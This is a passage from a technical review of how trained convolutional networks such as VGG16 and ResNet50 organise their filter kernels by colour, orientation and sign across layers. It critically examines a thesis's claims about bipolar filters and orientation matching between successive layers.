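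ImageNet's own statistics show how strong this similarity is. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton applied principal component analysis to the red, green and blue values of its training images, so that they could vary the lighting artificially during training. Facebook's published code for training ResNets uses the same method and includes the results for a random sample of ImageNet images:

| Direction of variation | Red, green and blue weights | Share of variance |
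|---|---|---|
| Dark to light | 0.57, 0.58, 0.58 | 90% |
| Blue to orange | 0.72, 0.00, −0.69 | 8% |
| Green to violet | 0.40, −0.81, 0.42 | 2% |

These figures imply a correlation of 0.89 between red and green, 0.90 between green and blue, and 0.77 between red and blue. These are correlations between pixel values, so they partly reflect differences in overall brightness between images. Correlations between local gradients matter more for edge detectors and could be somewhat different.

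This similarity leads to similar kernels during training. A filter has one output, so the same error signal applies to all three of its kernels at each position. Each weight also changes in proportion to the input it multiplies, so three nearly identical patches give the three kernels nearly the same update.

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) predicts that this training produces striped first-layer filters, each in one of three uncorrelated mixtures of red, green and blue. One mixture is brightness. The other two are close to blue-yellow and red-green, which would explain the opposed channels. The filters learned from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 matched the prediction.

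In terms of the formula at the start of this section, each filter should have one striped pattern $K$ and one set of multipliers. The brightness mixture has three multipliers of the same sign, so its kernels are aligned, while the colour mixtures need opposite signs. If the directions in the table were the right mixtures, a blue-orange filter would have opposed red and blue kernels and almost no green kernel, and a green-violet filter would have a green kernel opposed to the other two. However, more than one set of mixtures can make the channels uncorrelated, and which channels oppose each other depends on the set.

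The theory concerns contrastive learning, whereas VGG16 and ResNet50 were trained with labels. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) provides some evidence that the same applies to training with labels. It found that the colour units in AlexNet's first layer were broadly tuned to two uncorrelated directions in colour space.

A network can learn a similar division even without labels or a contrastive loss. In *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019) used a rule that moves the filter responding most strongly to an image patch closer to that patch and pushes a lower-ranked filter away. Most of the resulting filters were black and white, many responding to oriented edges, and the colour filters were less selective for orientation. This is good evidence that the images themselves make such a division more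 likely. But the rule makes filters resemble image patches almost by design, and Grinberg and colleagues note that their filters look very different from those of AlexNet and ResNet-18.

Colour is more useful to a classifier than its small share of the variance suggests. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) replaced one channel at a time with the average of the other two and tested a trained ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 69.7 percent to 62.1 without the true green channel, 60.6 without blue and 56.5 without red. Green mattered least, as one would expect if it is usually close to the average of red and blue. Rafegas and colleagues found that VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5 to 51.1 percent on grey versions of its test images. Both tests somewhat exaggerate the value of colour, because the networks had never trained on such images. In a fairer comparison,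 Harris and colleagues trained networks on grey images from the start, and these were generally less accurate than their colour networks.

Harris and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled red, green and blue channels. Shuffling leaves brightness edges in place but makes the colours inconsistent from one image to the next. These networks still developed spatially opponent units, but far fewer colour-opponent ones than networks trained on normal images.

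## Do channels share an orientation in deeper filters?

In the first layer, the three kernels of a filter with a strong gradient usually point the same way. Deeper filters in VGG16 and ResNet50 have between 64 and 512 kernels. In the deeper filters that Frija-Altarac plotted, each filter's kernel gradients scatter along one axis, on both sides of zero. This finding rests on plots, and it does not imply that a filter's kernels are copies of one pattern or that a whole layer prefers one axis.

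### The scatter plots

Frija-Altarac used the ImageNet weights that come with the Keras neural network library and ranked the filters in each layer by size. The main figure shows 20 filters, the five strongest from the middle layers and the five strongest from the deep layers of both VGG16 and ResNet50. An appendix shows the ten strongest filters in every layer with 3 by 3 kernels, which is 130 of the 4,224 filters in VGG16 and 160 of the 3,776 in ResNet50's 3 by 3 layers. The share shown is smallest in the deepest layers, where ten filters are 2 percent of 512, compared with 16 percent in a layer with 64.

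The thesis calls the filters in its main figure typical and lists bipolar structure in filters "throughout the network" among its findings. The plots can't establish either claim, because they include only the strongest filters. The thesis also gives no coherence score for any filter or layer. Each appendix plot has an arrow marking the dominant orientation, but the calculation produces an arrow even for a round cloud with no dominant orientation.

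Chance still doesn't explain a clearly stretched cloud in a deep layer well. A cloud that is twice as long as it is wide has a coherence of 0.6. A random filter with Gaussian weights reaches that coherence with a probability below $10^{-6}$ if it has 64 kernels, and below $10^{-49}$ if it has 512. As with single kernels, picking the strongest filters doesn't change these probabilities.

These probabilities assume that many kernels contribute to the cloud. With $r_k$ again for the length of each gradient, the number that effectively contribute is

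$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k r_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k r_k^4}$$

If ten equally strong kernels account for nearly all of a filter's gradient, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 10, however many weak kernels lie near the origin. A coherence of 0.6 would then occur by chance in roughly one filter in 40. Anyone can compute $n_{\text{eff}}$ from the public weights, and it would be useful to print beside each plot.

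Frija-Altarac does not measure alignment among channels in the shorter preprint with Toews or in the CVPR supplement, both of which focus on frequency components and on how kernels shift image content. The evidence for bipolar filters therefore comes from the thesis.

### Both sides of zero

About half of a deep filter's kernels fall on each side of zero, as expected by chance, so the shared axis is what needs explaining. In the first layer, by contrast, the three kernels agree in sign more often than expected by chance.

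Frija-Altarac reports a similar balance for the DC components. A second set of appendix plots shows each kernel's position along the filter's main axis against its signed symmetric part, and the average of the symmetric parts is usually close to zero. Such a filter adds the local average of some channels and subtracts that of others, so the contributions would roughly cancel if every input channel held the same constant value. Random filters also have DC components that average about zero, so this balance alone is not evidence of training.

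As further support for bipolarity, Frija-Altarac cites *Curve Detectors* by Cammarata and colleagues (2020), which found that units tuned to one orientation also respond to the same stimulus turned by 180 degrees. But a bipolar filter does not automatically respond to both versions. For example, a filter with the edge kernel $E$ on channel $a$ and $-E$ on channel $b$ responds with 3 + 3 = 6 when $a$ is active in the right column of the patch and $b$ in the left column. If the two activity patterns swap sides, the response is −6, which rectification turns into 0.

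The filter would respond equally after a half turn of the image if the turn also exchanged the two channels. Suppose $a$ and $b$ detect edges of opposite polarity. A half turn moves the feature on the right to the left and turns an $a$ feature into a $b$ feature, so the filter receives the same input and again responds with 6. Opposed kernels could therefore produce the tuning curves, but only if the input channels have a particular relationship, and a scatter plot of one filter's kernels doesn't show whether they do.

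### Sharing an axis or sharing a pattern

Write $g_{o,c}$ for the gradient of the kernel that connects input channel $c$ to filter $o$. In their exact forms, the three claims are:

| Claim | Exact form | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The kernels of a filter share an axis | $g_{o,c}=t_{o,c}\,(\cos\theta_o,\ \sin\theta_o)$ | DC components and finer structure within a filter; the axis from filter to filter |
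| The kernels of a filter are copies up to sign and scale | $W_{o,c}=s_{o,c}\,K_o$ | The pattern $K_o$ from filter to filter |
| The whole layer shares an axis | $g_{o,c}=t_{o,c}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$ | DC components and finer structure everywhere |

The numbers $t_{o,c}$ and $s_{o,c}$ can be positive or negative. Trained kernels satisfy none of these equations exactly, so each claim is a matter of degree.

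Kernels that are scaled copies of one pattern share an axis only if that pattern has a gradient. For example, $B$, $-B$ and $2B$ are perfect copies of a blur and have no axis. Kernels can also share an axis without being copies. Adding 1 to every weight of $E$ and $-E$ leaves their gradients opposite but gives them a cosine similarity of only 0.2.

The two properties can come apart in realistic proportions. In VGG16, the DC and gradient components hold 79 percent of the squared weights on average. Imagine a filter in which the DC component holds 40 percent, the gradient along the main axis 30 percent and the gradient across it 9 percent. The coherence is (30 − 9)/(30 + 9), or 0.54, so a gradient plot would show a clear axis. How far the kernels are copies depends on whether the DC component and the main gradient rise and fall together from channel to channel:

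- If they vary independently, the best single pattern is a plain blur, which accounts for 40 percent of the squared weights and has no axis at all.
- If they always keep the same proportion, one pattern that combines blur and gradient accounts for 70 percent.
- A correlation of about 0.4 between them gives 50 percent, the average that Haase and Amthor found for their blueprints.

Haase and Amthor's figure is therefore mainly evidence about whether a filter's kernels are scaled copies of one another, while the gradient plots in the thesis are mainly evidence about whether the kernels share an axis. The thesis's appendix plots that include the symmetric part could help distinguish these cases. If the kernels were scaled copies, the dots would fall on a single line through the origin, tilted if the shared pattern has both a blur and a gradient. If the kernels shared only an axis, the dots would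 spread out in both directions. The thesis comments on the average height of the dots in these plots but not on any tilt.

### A few patterns for a whole layer

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, give independent evidence of how trained networks combine spatial patterns with channels. They trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16 with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. They enlarged its kernels to 7 by 7 to make the patterns easier to see, and also trained versions with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 kernels. For each layer, they pooled the kernels of all filters and input channels and computed the main patterns of variation, as in principal component analysis.

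From the second layer on, the same patterns appeared at every depth, though slightly wider in deeper layers, and a few of them dominated. The layers differed mainly in how much variance each pattern explained. The corresponding patterns also looked alike across the three kernel sizes and across networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They even appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on ImageNet images with random labels, so most of them must come from the statistics of the images. Frija-Altarac cites a related result by Fukuzaki and Ikehara (2022), whose principal components for VGG16 resemble the DC and gradient patterns.

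If five patterns $f_1,\dots,f_5$ are enough for a layer, every kernel in it has the form

$$W_{o,c}=\sum_{m=1}^{5}a_{o,c,m}\,f_m$$

This does not restrict how the kernels within a filter relate to each other. One kernel could be mostly $f_1$, the next mostly $f_2$, and a third an equal mixture. For the kernels to be scaled copies of each other, the five coefficients would have to keep the same proportions in every channel, so that $a_{o,c,m}=s_{o,c}\,b_{o,m}$. Guth and Ménard pooled the kernels before looking for patterns, which removes the information needed to check this.

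They also built a network in which each layer applies the first five patterns and their negatives, all frozen, to every input channel separately. The layer then rectifies and normalises the results and combines them using 1 by 1 weights. Only the 1 by 1 weights are trained, and the network recovers most of the performance of the ordinary network.

This might look like proof that a filter needs only a few patterns with positive and negative multipliers, but the design is more flexible than that. It learns ten numbers for each pair of input and output channels. An ordinary layer learns 49 with 7 by 7 kernels but only nine with 3 by 3 kernels, and Haase and Amthor's blueprint layer learns one. The position of the rectification matters too. For a response $z$ to one of the patterns, the layer has both $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ available, and

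$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=|z|$$

A channel contributes as it would in an ordinary convolution if its two halves have opposite weights, and contributes the strength of an edge, regardless of which side is brighter, if the weights are equal. A single ordinary layer can't do the latter, because it adds up its channels before rectifying. The good performance therefore shows that fixed spatial patterns are sufficient when the channel weights are learned, but it doesn't show whether ordinary filters consist of aligned and opposed copies.

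### Do the channel weights repeat between networks?

In such a network, everything that distinguishes one filter from another is in the channel weights, including their signs. Guth and Ménard tested whether two separately trained networks learn similar ones. The weights can't be compared directly, since channel 12 in one network has no particular connection with channel 12 in the other. They therefore ran the same images through both networks and found the rotation $A$ that best maps the channel values $\phi(x)$ of the first onto the values $\phi'(x)$ of the second:

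$$\min_{A^{\mathsf T}A=I}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert A\,\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\big\rVert^2$$

They applied the same rotation to the weights of the next layer, then compared the main patterns of variation among the weights. On their similarity scale, 0 is the level for a randomly rotated copy of the same weight statistics, and 1 is the level for a fresh sample drawn from those statistics.

Two networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights had very similar channel patterns. Networks trained on different sets of photographs also had similar patterns over a range of layers, though the similarity decreased towards the output. But the similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different random labels resembled each other up to the fifth layer, so random labels also lead to a consistent solution, though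 not the same one as true labels. All these comparisons used networks with frozen patterns and images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Together with the earlier result, this suggests that the spatial patterns are nearly the same whatever the labels, while the channel weights depend heavily on the task. If ordinary networks behave the same way, the division of a filter's channels into aligned and opposed groups should be partly reproducible across training runs, because it depends on the channel weights. Guth and Ménard did not test this for individual filters. They compared the statistics of whole layers and did not try to interpret single channel patterns.

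### Matching kernels after flips and rotations

Another way to look for copies is to sort kernels into clusters and represent each kernel by its cluster's typical member. This can also compress a network, since it requires storing only a short list of patterns, plus a cluster number and a multiplier for each kernel. The list becomes shorter if a kernel can match a flipped or rotated pattern. A pattern on a square grid has eight such versions, including the original, or 16 if its sign can also change.

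Each freedom added to a test makes a match weaker evidence about orientation. The table shows three tests applied to small filters. "$E+1$" means $E$ with 1 added to every weight.

| Kernels in the filter | One axis | Copies up to sign and scale | Copies if flips and rotations also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E,\ -E,\ 2E$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $E+1,\ -E+1$ | yes | no | yes |
| $E,\ E+1$ | yes | no | no |
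| $B,\ -B,\ 2B$ | no axis | yes | yes |
| $E$ and $E$ turned by 90° | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most here. A clustering method that permits rotations puts vertical-edge and horizontal-edge detectors in the same cluster, so a filter whose kernels point in four different directions could look uniform. Good compression under such a method is evidence that a network uses few shapes, but not that channels share an axis. Babaiee and colleagues avoid this problem with the eight shapes they found in depthwise networks, because their matching rule merges a shape with its negative but keeps horizontal and vertical gradients separate.

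Allowing more ways for kernels to match also raises the agreement expected by chance. About 0.5 percent of random pairs of 3 by 3 kernels have a cosine similarity above 0.8 or below −0.8. Counting the best match among eight flips and rotations can raise that share up to eightfold, to about 4 percent. A long list of patterns likewise gives a random kernel many more chances to match one. A clustering result therefore needs a random baseline with the same list length and the same permitted changes.

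### When the axis belongs to the layer

The strongest deep filters are vertical in both networks. Frija-Altarac connects this with weight banding, a tendency of the final layers to converge on one orientation. If a whole layer shares an orientation, the same plots are weaker evidence that each filter has its own.

A short calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose all $n$ filters in a layer have the same coherence $c$ and equally strong gradients, and filter $o$ has its axis at angle $\theta_o$. Shuffling the kernels among the filters produces filters that each resemble the layer as a whole, and with many kernels per filter their coherence is approximately

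$$c_{\text{shuffled}}\approx c\,\Big|\frac1n\sum_{o=1}^{n}e^{2i\theta_o}\Big|$$

The second factor is the coherence of the axes themselves. For a layer whose filters have a coherence of 0.6, the consequences are:

| Axes of the filters | Real filters | Shuffled filters |
|---|---|---|
| All vertical | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly within 30° of vertical | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly over all orientations | 0.60 | close to 0 |

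Guth and Ménard's results are compatible with all three cases. A layer that prefers vertical gradients can have the same patterns as one that doesn't, but with more of its variance in the vertical pattern. Guth and Ménard found that layers differ mainly in how the variance is distributed among the patterns.

The arrows in the thesis's appendix would allow a rough estimate of the second factor for every layer. Ten axes at random orientations give a typical value of 0.32 for this factor, so ten filters are enough to distinguish a strongly vertical layer from one whose orientations are evenly spread, but too few to detect a mild preference. The ten strongest filters may also differ from the rest of the layer.

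Middle layers are a better place to look for filters that each have their own axis. Frija-Altarac describes only the deep filters as vertical, which suggests that the middle filters vary in axis. If they do, shuffling would sharply lower their coherence, and most of the agreement among channels visible in their plots would be specific to each filter.

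## Are orientations matched between successive layers?

Orientations appear to be matched between successive layers in VGG16, although the only direct measurement doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Frija-Altarac found that the kernels that take a channel as input tend to have gradients along the same axis as the filter that produces it.

### The angle histograms

Take a channel $c$ between two layers. Write $\theta_c$ for the dominant orientation of the filter that produces it, and $\phi_{o,c}$ for the gradient angle of the kernel through which filter $o$ in the next layer reads it. The quantity of interest is the difference

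$$\delta_{o,c}=\phi_{o,c}-\theta_c$$

Frija-Altarac computed this difference for every kernel and plotted a histogram for each pair of successive layers. The histograms weight each kernel by the strength of its antisymmetric part relative to the other kernels in its filter, so kernels with almost no gradient hardly affect the result. Unlike the scatter plots of bipolar filters, the histograms include all the filters in each layer.

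The histogram is flat before training, but afterwards it peaks at 0 and 180 degrees and dips at right angles. All 12 pairs of successive layers in VGG16 show this pattern, including the four pairs with a pooling step between them.

This analysis leaves out ResNet50 because its skip connections and 1 by 1 layers mix the channels between one 3 by 3 layer and the next. The result therefore comes from one trained network.

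The thesis calls the correlation strong but gives no number for it. A simple score would be the weighted average

$$A=\frac{\sum w_{o,c}\cos 2\delta_{o,c}}{\sum w_{o,c}}$$

where $w_{o,c}$ is the weight of each kernel in the histogram. $A$ is 1 if every kernel is parallel to the filter it reads, 0 if the angles are unrelated, and −1 if they are all perpendicular. A clear peak can go with a low score. Suppose the histogram follows a cosine and its peaks are twice as high as its dips. Then $A$ is only 0.17, and 61 percent of the weight lies within 45 degrees of the filter's axis, compared with 50 percent by chance.

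### What the peaks can't show

The histogram's two peaks can't be used to separate kernels that point the same way as the filter they read from kernels that point the opposite way. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so whether the software returns $\theta_c$ or $\theta_c+180$ degrees is arbitrary. Even if every kernel pointed in exactly the same direction as its filter, the differences could fall into both peaks. Folding the histogram to run from 0 to 90 degrees would therefore lose no real information.

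The sign could be recovered for the first pair of layers. There, the three kernels of a filter with a strong gradient usually point the same way, so the sum of their gradients gives a direction as well as an axis. Using the sum would also avoid the false axis that subtracting the mean gradient can produce in such filters. In deeper filters, the aligned and opposed kernels nearly cancel, so the sum has no reliable direction.

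A more serious problem is that two layers can agree without any matching between individual filters and kernels. If both layers are mostly vertical, a kernel will usually be parallel to whichever filter it happens to read. Let $p$ be the coherence of the filters' axes in one layer and $q$ the weighted coherence of all the kernel gradients in the next. If the pairing is random and both layers prefer the same axis, the expected score is

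$$A_{\text{chance}}\approx p\,q$$

For example, if the axes in both layers are spread evenly within 30 degrees of vertical, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.83 and the expected score is 0.68. No kernel would be more than 60 degrees from its filter's axis, and the histogram would have high peaks at 0 and 180 degrees.

The strongest deep filters in VGG16 are vertical, so some of the deep layers' peaks probably arise this way. The flat histogram for untrained weights can't rule this out, because an untrained layer has no preferred axis. The right control is to shuffle which filter feeds which set of kernels, which preserves both layers' preferences. A score higher than the shuffled one would be evidence of matching. This test needs only the public weights, but its sample size should be the number of filters, not the number of kernels. If all the kernels reading a channel shared an axis, the score for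 64 filters would vary by about 0.09 by chance, however many kernels there were.

The earlier layers are better evidence of matching, because the thesis describes only the deep filters as vertical, yet the peaks appear from the first pair onwards. A general preference for the horizontal and vertical axes of the pixel grid wouldn't explain the peaks either. If half the filters and half the kernels were horizontal and the rest vertical, pairing them at random would produce as many right angles as parallels. Some real matching therefore seems likely in the early and middle layers, but how much is unknown.

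### Less signal at right angles

Frija-Altarac connects the histograms with the fact that two successive gradient filters let the least signal through when they are at right angles. The table shows why, using a long vertical edge as an example. It gives the values along one row of the image after applying the edge detector $E$ and then one of several kernels, with rectification after each step.

| Step | Values in eight neighbouring columns |
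|---|---|
| Image | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After $E$ | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| After $E$, then $E$ | 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After $E$, then $-E$ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0 |
| After $E$, then $E$ turned by 90° | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After $E$, then the blur $B$ | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

The first $E$ turns the edge into a vertical band. The band varies from left to right but not from top to bottom, so a kernel with a vertical gradient gives no response. $E$ and $-E$ give equally strong responses in different places. The mechanism therefore favours a shared axis but not matching signs.

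For a chain of gradient filters at angles $\theta_i$ and an edge whose gradient lies at $\theta_I$, the thesis gives the strength of the final response as proportional to

$$\prod_i\cos(\theta_I-\theta_i)$$

The thesis tested pairs of gradient filters on a circle, a single bright pixel and random noise. In each case, the signal was weakest when the two filters were at right angles. Finer antisymmetric patterns behaved the same way, except for saddles, which lost the most signal at 45 degrees because that rotation makes a saddle orthogonal to the original.

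The thesis describes this loss as independent of the input image, but that doesn't follow from the formula. On an edge whose gradient lies at 45 degrees, two horizontal-gradient filters give $\cos 45°\times\cos 45°$, or 0.5. A horizontal one followed by a vertical one also gives 0.5 in size. The difference appears only on average. If edges of all orientations are equally common and $\delta$ is the angle between the two filters, the average squared response is

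$$\frac14+\frac18\cos 2\delta$$

which is 3/8 for parallel filters and 1/8 for perpendicular ones. Perpendicular pairs thus pass a third as much energy as parallel pairs.

Without rectification in between, $E$ followed by $E$ turned by 90 degrees is equivalent to a single 5 by 5 saddle kernel, which responds to corners but not to straight edges. Some perpendicular pairs may therefore be useful in a network that has to detect corners.

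The loss also applies only to the gradient part of a kernel. A blur passes on the band regardless of the band's orientation (last row of the table), and the strongest kernels in VGG16's deep layers are mostly symmetric.

Frija-Altarac notes that the histograms resemble the curve of transmitted signal and suggests that the network learns to suppress signals with mismatched orientations. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because any smooth histogram that repeats every 180 degrees, with one peak and one dip in each half turn, looks much like a cosine whatever its cause. Training could also compensate for a weak signal by making the next weights larger. Attenuation is a plausible reason for matching, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

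### Moving and spreading

The table also shows activity shifting position. The first $E$ leaves a band centred on the edge. A second $E$ shifts the band one column left, and applying $-E$ instead shifts it one column right. The sliding operation used here moves activity against the kernel's gradient, whereas true convolution, which the thesis uses in its demonstrations, moves it with the gradient.

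Rectification allows a pure gradient kernel to move activity in one direction across layers. Applied to a single bright pixel, the kernel produces a positive copy on one side and a negative copy on the other. Rectification removes the negative copy, and the positive copy moves in the same direction again in the next layer if the kernel is the same. If the kernels alternate between $E$ and $-E$, the activity moves back and forth with no net displacement. A blurring kernel spreads activity evenly in all directions.

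Most kernels mix blur and gradient. Frija-Altarac tested 3 by 3 kernels with different proportions of blur and horizontal gradient, applying each one ten times to a single bright pixel. Positions and spreads are in pixels along the central row, and the spread is a standard deviation. Without rectification, the average uses absolute values.

| Antisymmetric share β² | Distance moved with rectification | Spread with rectification | Distance moved without rectification |
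|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.72 | 1.04 | 7.45 |
| 0.75 | 8.86 | 0.67 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the same with and without rectification because no weight in that kernel is negative, which leaves rectification nothing to remove. This holds for any such mixture with β² up to 0.4, and the distance moved per layer is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt6}\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}$$

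At β² = 0.4, this is already two thirds of a pixel per layer, out of a maximum of one. So movement can occur without rectification, which matters once the gradient is strong enough to make some weights negative.

The thesis's abstract describes the speed as linearly related to β², but its plots show the squared distance, which fits the figures above better. The speed itself is closer to β. The shorter preprint by Frija-Altarac and Toews reaches the same relation through an analogy with special relativity, in which the blur corresponds to mass and the gradient to momentum. The analogy suggests a formula but doesn't prove it, and the exact expression for small β² is slightly different. At β = 0.5, for instance, the pixel moves 0.47 per layer.

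Larger shapes don't always stay intact as they move through the layers. In another demonstration in the thesis, a disc with a radius of 19 pixels remained a disc while moving 47 pixels in 100 layers when β² was 0.25. With a pure gradient, the first layer removed everything but one edge, and that edge then moved about one pixel per layer.

All these demonstrations use a single channel and repeat one kernel, or alternate it with its negative. Each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers sums many channels before rectifying. In a bipolar filter, the aligned channels shift activity one way and the opposed channels the other, and there is no simple rule for where the summed activity ends up.

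### A theorem that needs non-negative weights

The thesis states as a theorem that a symmetric filter followed by rectification never moves the centre of mass of the activity. This is false for kernels with negative weights, as a one-dimensional example shows. Place the values 3 and 1 at positions 0 and 1, so that the centre of mass is at

$$\frac{3\times0+1\times1}{3+1}=0.25$$

The symmetric kernel (−1, 1, −1) gives −3, 2, −2 and −1 at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2. Rectification leaves only the 2 at position 0, which moves the centre of mass from 0.25 to 0. The same happens in two dimensions with a 3 by 3 kernel that has 1 in the centre, −1 at the middle of each side and 0 in the corners.

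The proof in the thesis relies on superposition, meaning that the response to a sum is the sum of the responses, and this fails under rectification. Before rectification, the four outputs in the example have their centre of mass at 0.25. The theorem holds when the input and all the weights are non-negative, because rectification then changes nothing. It therefore applies to plain blurs but not to sharpening kernels or kernels with a positive centre and a negative surround, which are common among trained depthwise kernels.

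### Could this enlarge receptive fields?

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it at all. Ten 3 by 3 layers, each moving one pixel at a time, give a field 21 pixels wide. The effective receptive field is the part that influences the unit noticeably, and it is usually smaller. Luo, Li, Urtasun and Zemel (2016) found that its width in an untrained network grows only with the square root of the number of layers, and that training typically enlarges it towards the theoretical size for reasons that remain unclear.

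Frija-Altarac proposes that matched orientations cause this growth. In the simulations, repeated blurring spreads a pixel by $\sqrt{2n/3}$ after $n$ layers, which is 2.6 pixels after ten layers and 8.2 after 100. A repeated gradient carries it 10 pixels after ten layers and 100 after 100. If successive layers share an axis, information could therefore travel much farther than through blurring alone.

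This remains a hypothesis. One passage in the thesis presents it as a finding, but the discussion leaves it to future work, and no experiment measures an effective receptive field. The argument also has a gap, because moving activity in one direction shifts a receptive field but doesn't necessarily widen it. Widening would require different paths through the network to move information in different directions. Bipolar filters could supply two opposite directions along one axis. If they do, a network whose deep filters are mostly vertical should have effective receptive fields taller than they are wide, which researchers could check. They could also shuffle the connections between layers, retrain briefly, and see whether the fields shrink.

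### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied what units in InceptionV1 detect, without measuring kernel gradients. Some units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. These curve detectors receive much of their input from simpler ones in an earlier layer.

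The weights between two such units form a 5 by 5 grid. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights, so the later unit responds to a matching piece of curve at each point along its own. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative and the earlier unit inhibits the later one. When the orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two units' curves align better.

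This is good evidence that orientations are matched between layers. Curves that face opposite ways differ by 180 degrees, and this difference, which the VGG16 histograms ignore, separates excitation from inhibition here. However, the evidence is qualitative. Olah and colleagues show examples and say the pattern holds for every similar pair, but they don't give a score. They also mention many smaller connections to other kinds of unit. Their 5 by 5 grids combine a 1 by 1 layer with the larger kernels after it, which ignores one rectification in between. A similar approximation might make it possible to measure orientation matching in ResNet50.

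The result doesn't confirm the thesis's measurement, because "orientation" means something different in each. In InceptionV1, the match is in the sign and shape of the kernel connecting two units. That kernel doesn't need to have a gradient parallel to the axis of the earlier filter, so a network could match the features its units detect without producing peaks in the angle histogram.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of these connections by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. The artificial units responded much like the real ones to synthetic curves of various radii and orientations, so the rules they had identified could reproduce most of the behaviour. But single units don't account for all of a layer's curve detection. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's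 activity as a larger set of features, and found detectors for orientations that fell in the gaps between the known units. These features are spread over several channels, so comparing one channel at a time would miss them.

### Filters that feed the same readers

If the next layer works best with inputs of matching orientation, filters that feed the same units in that layer might come to resemble each other. Tamura (2025) studied this in a modified AlexNet in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*. The network's first layer has 32 separate streams of two filters each, and the streams merge in pairs at each of the next four layers, leaving two at the end. The design doesn't force the two filters in a stream to be alike. Tamura trained 16 copies of the network on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights.

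Filters in the same stream became similar in how selective they were for orientation and colour. The evidence that they share a preferred orientation is less consistent. In the network Tamura presents in detail, preferred orientations were not significantly closer within streams than between them (p = 0.19). However, the difference between two filters' preferred orientations did vary with the number of layers before their outputs first met. Filters in the same stream had closer preferred orientations than filters whose outputs met only in the fourth layer. Tamura concludes from the full set of networks that filters in a stream tend to prefer similar orientations and colours.

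Two filters in that network had nearly the same preferred orientation, 1.2 and 1.7 degrees, but their stripes were 154 degrees out of phase. A phase difference of 180 degrees would make one the inverse of the other. Their responses to 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.62. Both feed into the same second-layer filters, which therefore receive nearly opposite signals about edges of one orientation.

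These comparisons are all between filters in the same layer, so they show that wiring influences which filters become similar, but they don't show that kernels in the next layer have matching gradients. Tamura also deleted first-layer filters to see which similarities mattered for classification. Accuracy fell further when the deleted filters in a stream had similar degrees of selectivity than when their selectivity differed. Whether they preferred the same orientation or colour made little difference.

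## Why does training produce aligned and opposed channels?

The loss of signal between perpendicular filters may explain why successive layers share an axis, but it doesn't explain opposed signs. Rectification can explain those. The other explanations, which are based on photographs, convolution itself or the design of a network's last layers, mainly concern the shapes and axes of kernels.

### One signal in two channels

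Before rectification, the output of an edge filter is a signed map $e$, which is positive where brightness rises in the filter's direction and negative where it falls. Rectification deletes the falls. The next layer can receive them only if a second filter has the opposite weights and so produces $\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$. Together, the two channels preserve the whole map:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(e)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$$

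Now suppose that a filter in the next layer applies a kernel $g$ to $e$. The sliding operation is linear, so

$$g\star e=g\star\mathrm{ReLU}(e)+(-g)\star\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$$

The filter therefore needs $g$ on the first channel and $-g$ on the second. If $g$ has a gradient, the two kernels share an axis and point in opposite directions.

The table shows how such a filter can act on one row of an image containing a thin bright line. Both the edge kernel and $g$ are $(-1, 0, 1)$.

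| Step | Values in eight neighbouring columns |
|---|---|
| Image | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Edge signal $e$ | 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Rises, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$ | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Falls, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| $-g$ on rises plus $g$ on falls | 0, −1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1, 0 |
| $g$ on both | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0 |

A bright line is a rise in brightness followed by a fall, so the opposed kernels reinforce each other where the line is. The aligned kernels in the last row respond the same way to rises and falls, and they detect the left boundary of the area that contains edges.

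Any two kernels on such a pair of channels are a mixture of these cases. If the kernels are $g_+$ and $g_-$, their combined response is

$$\frac{g_+-g_-}{2}\star e+\frac{g_++g_-}{2}\star|e|$$

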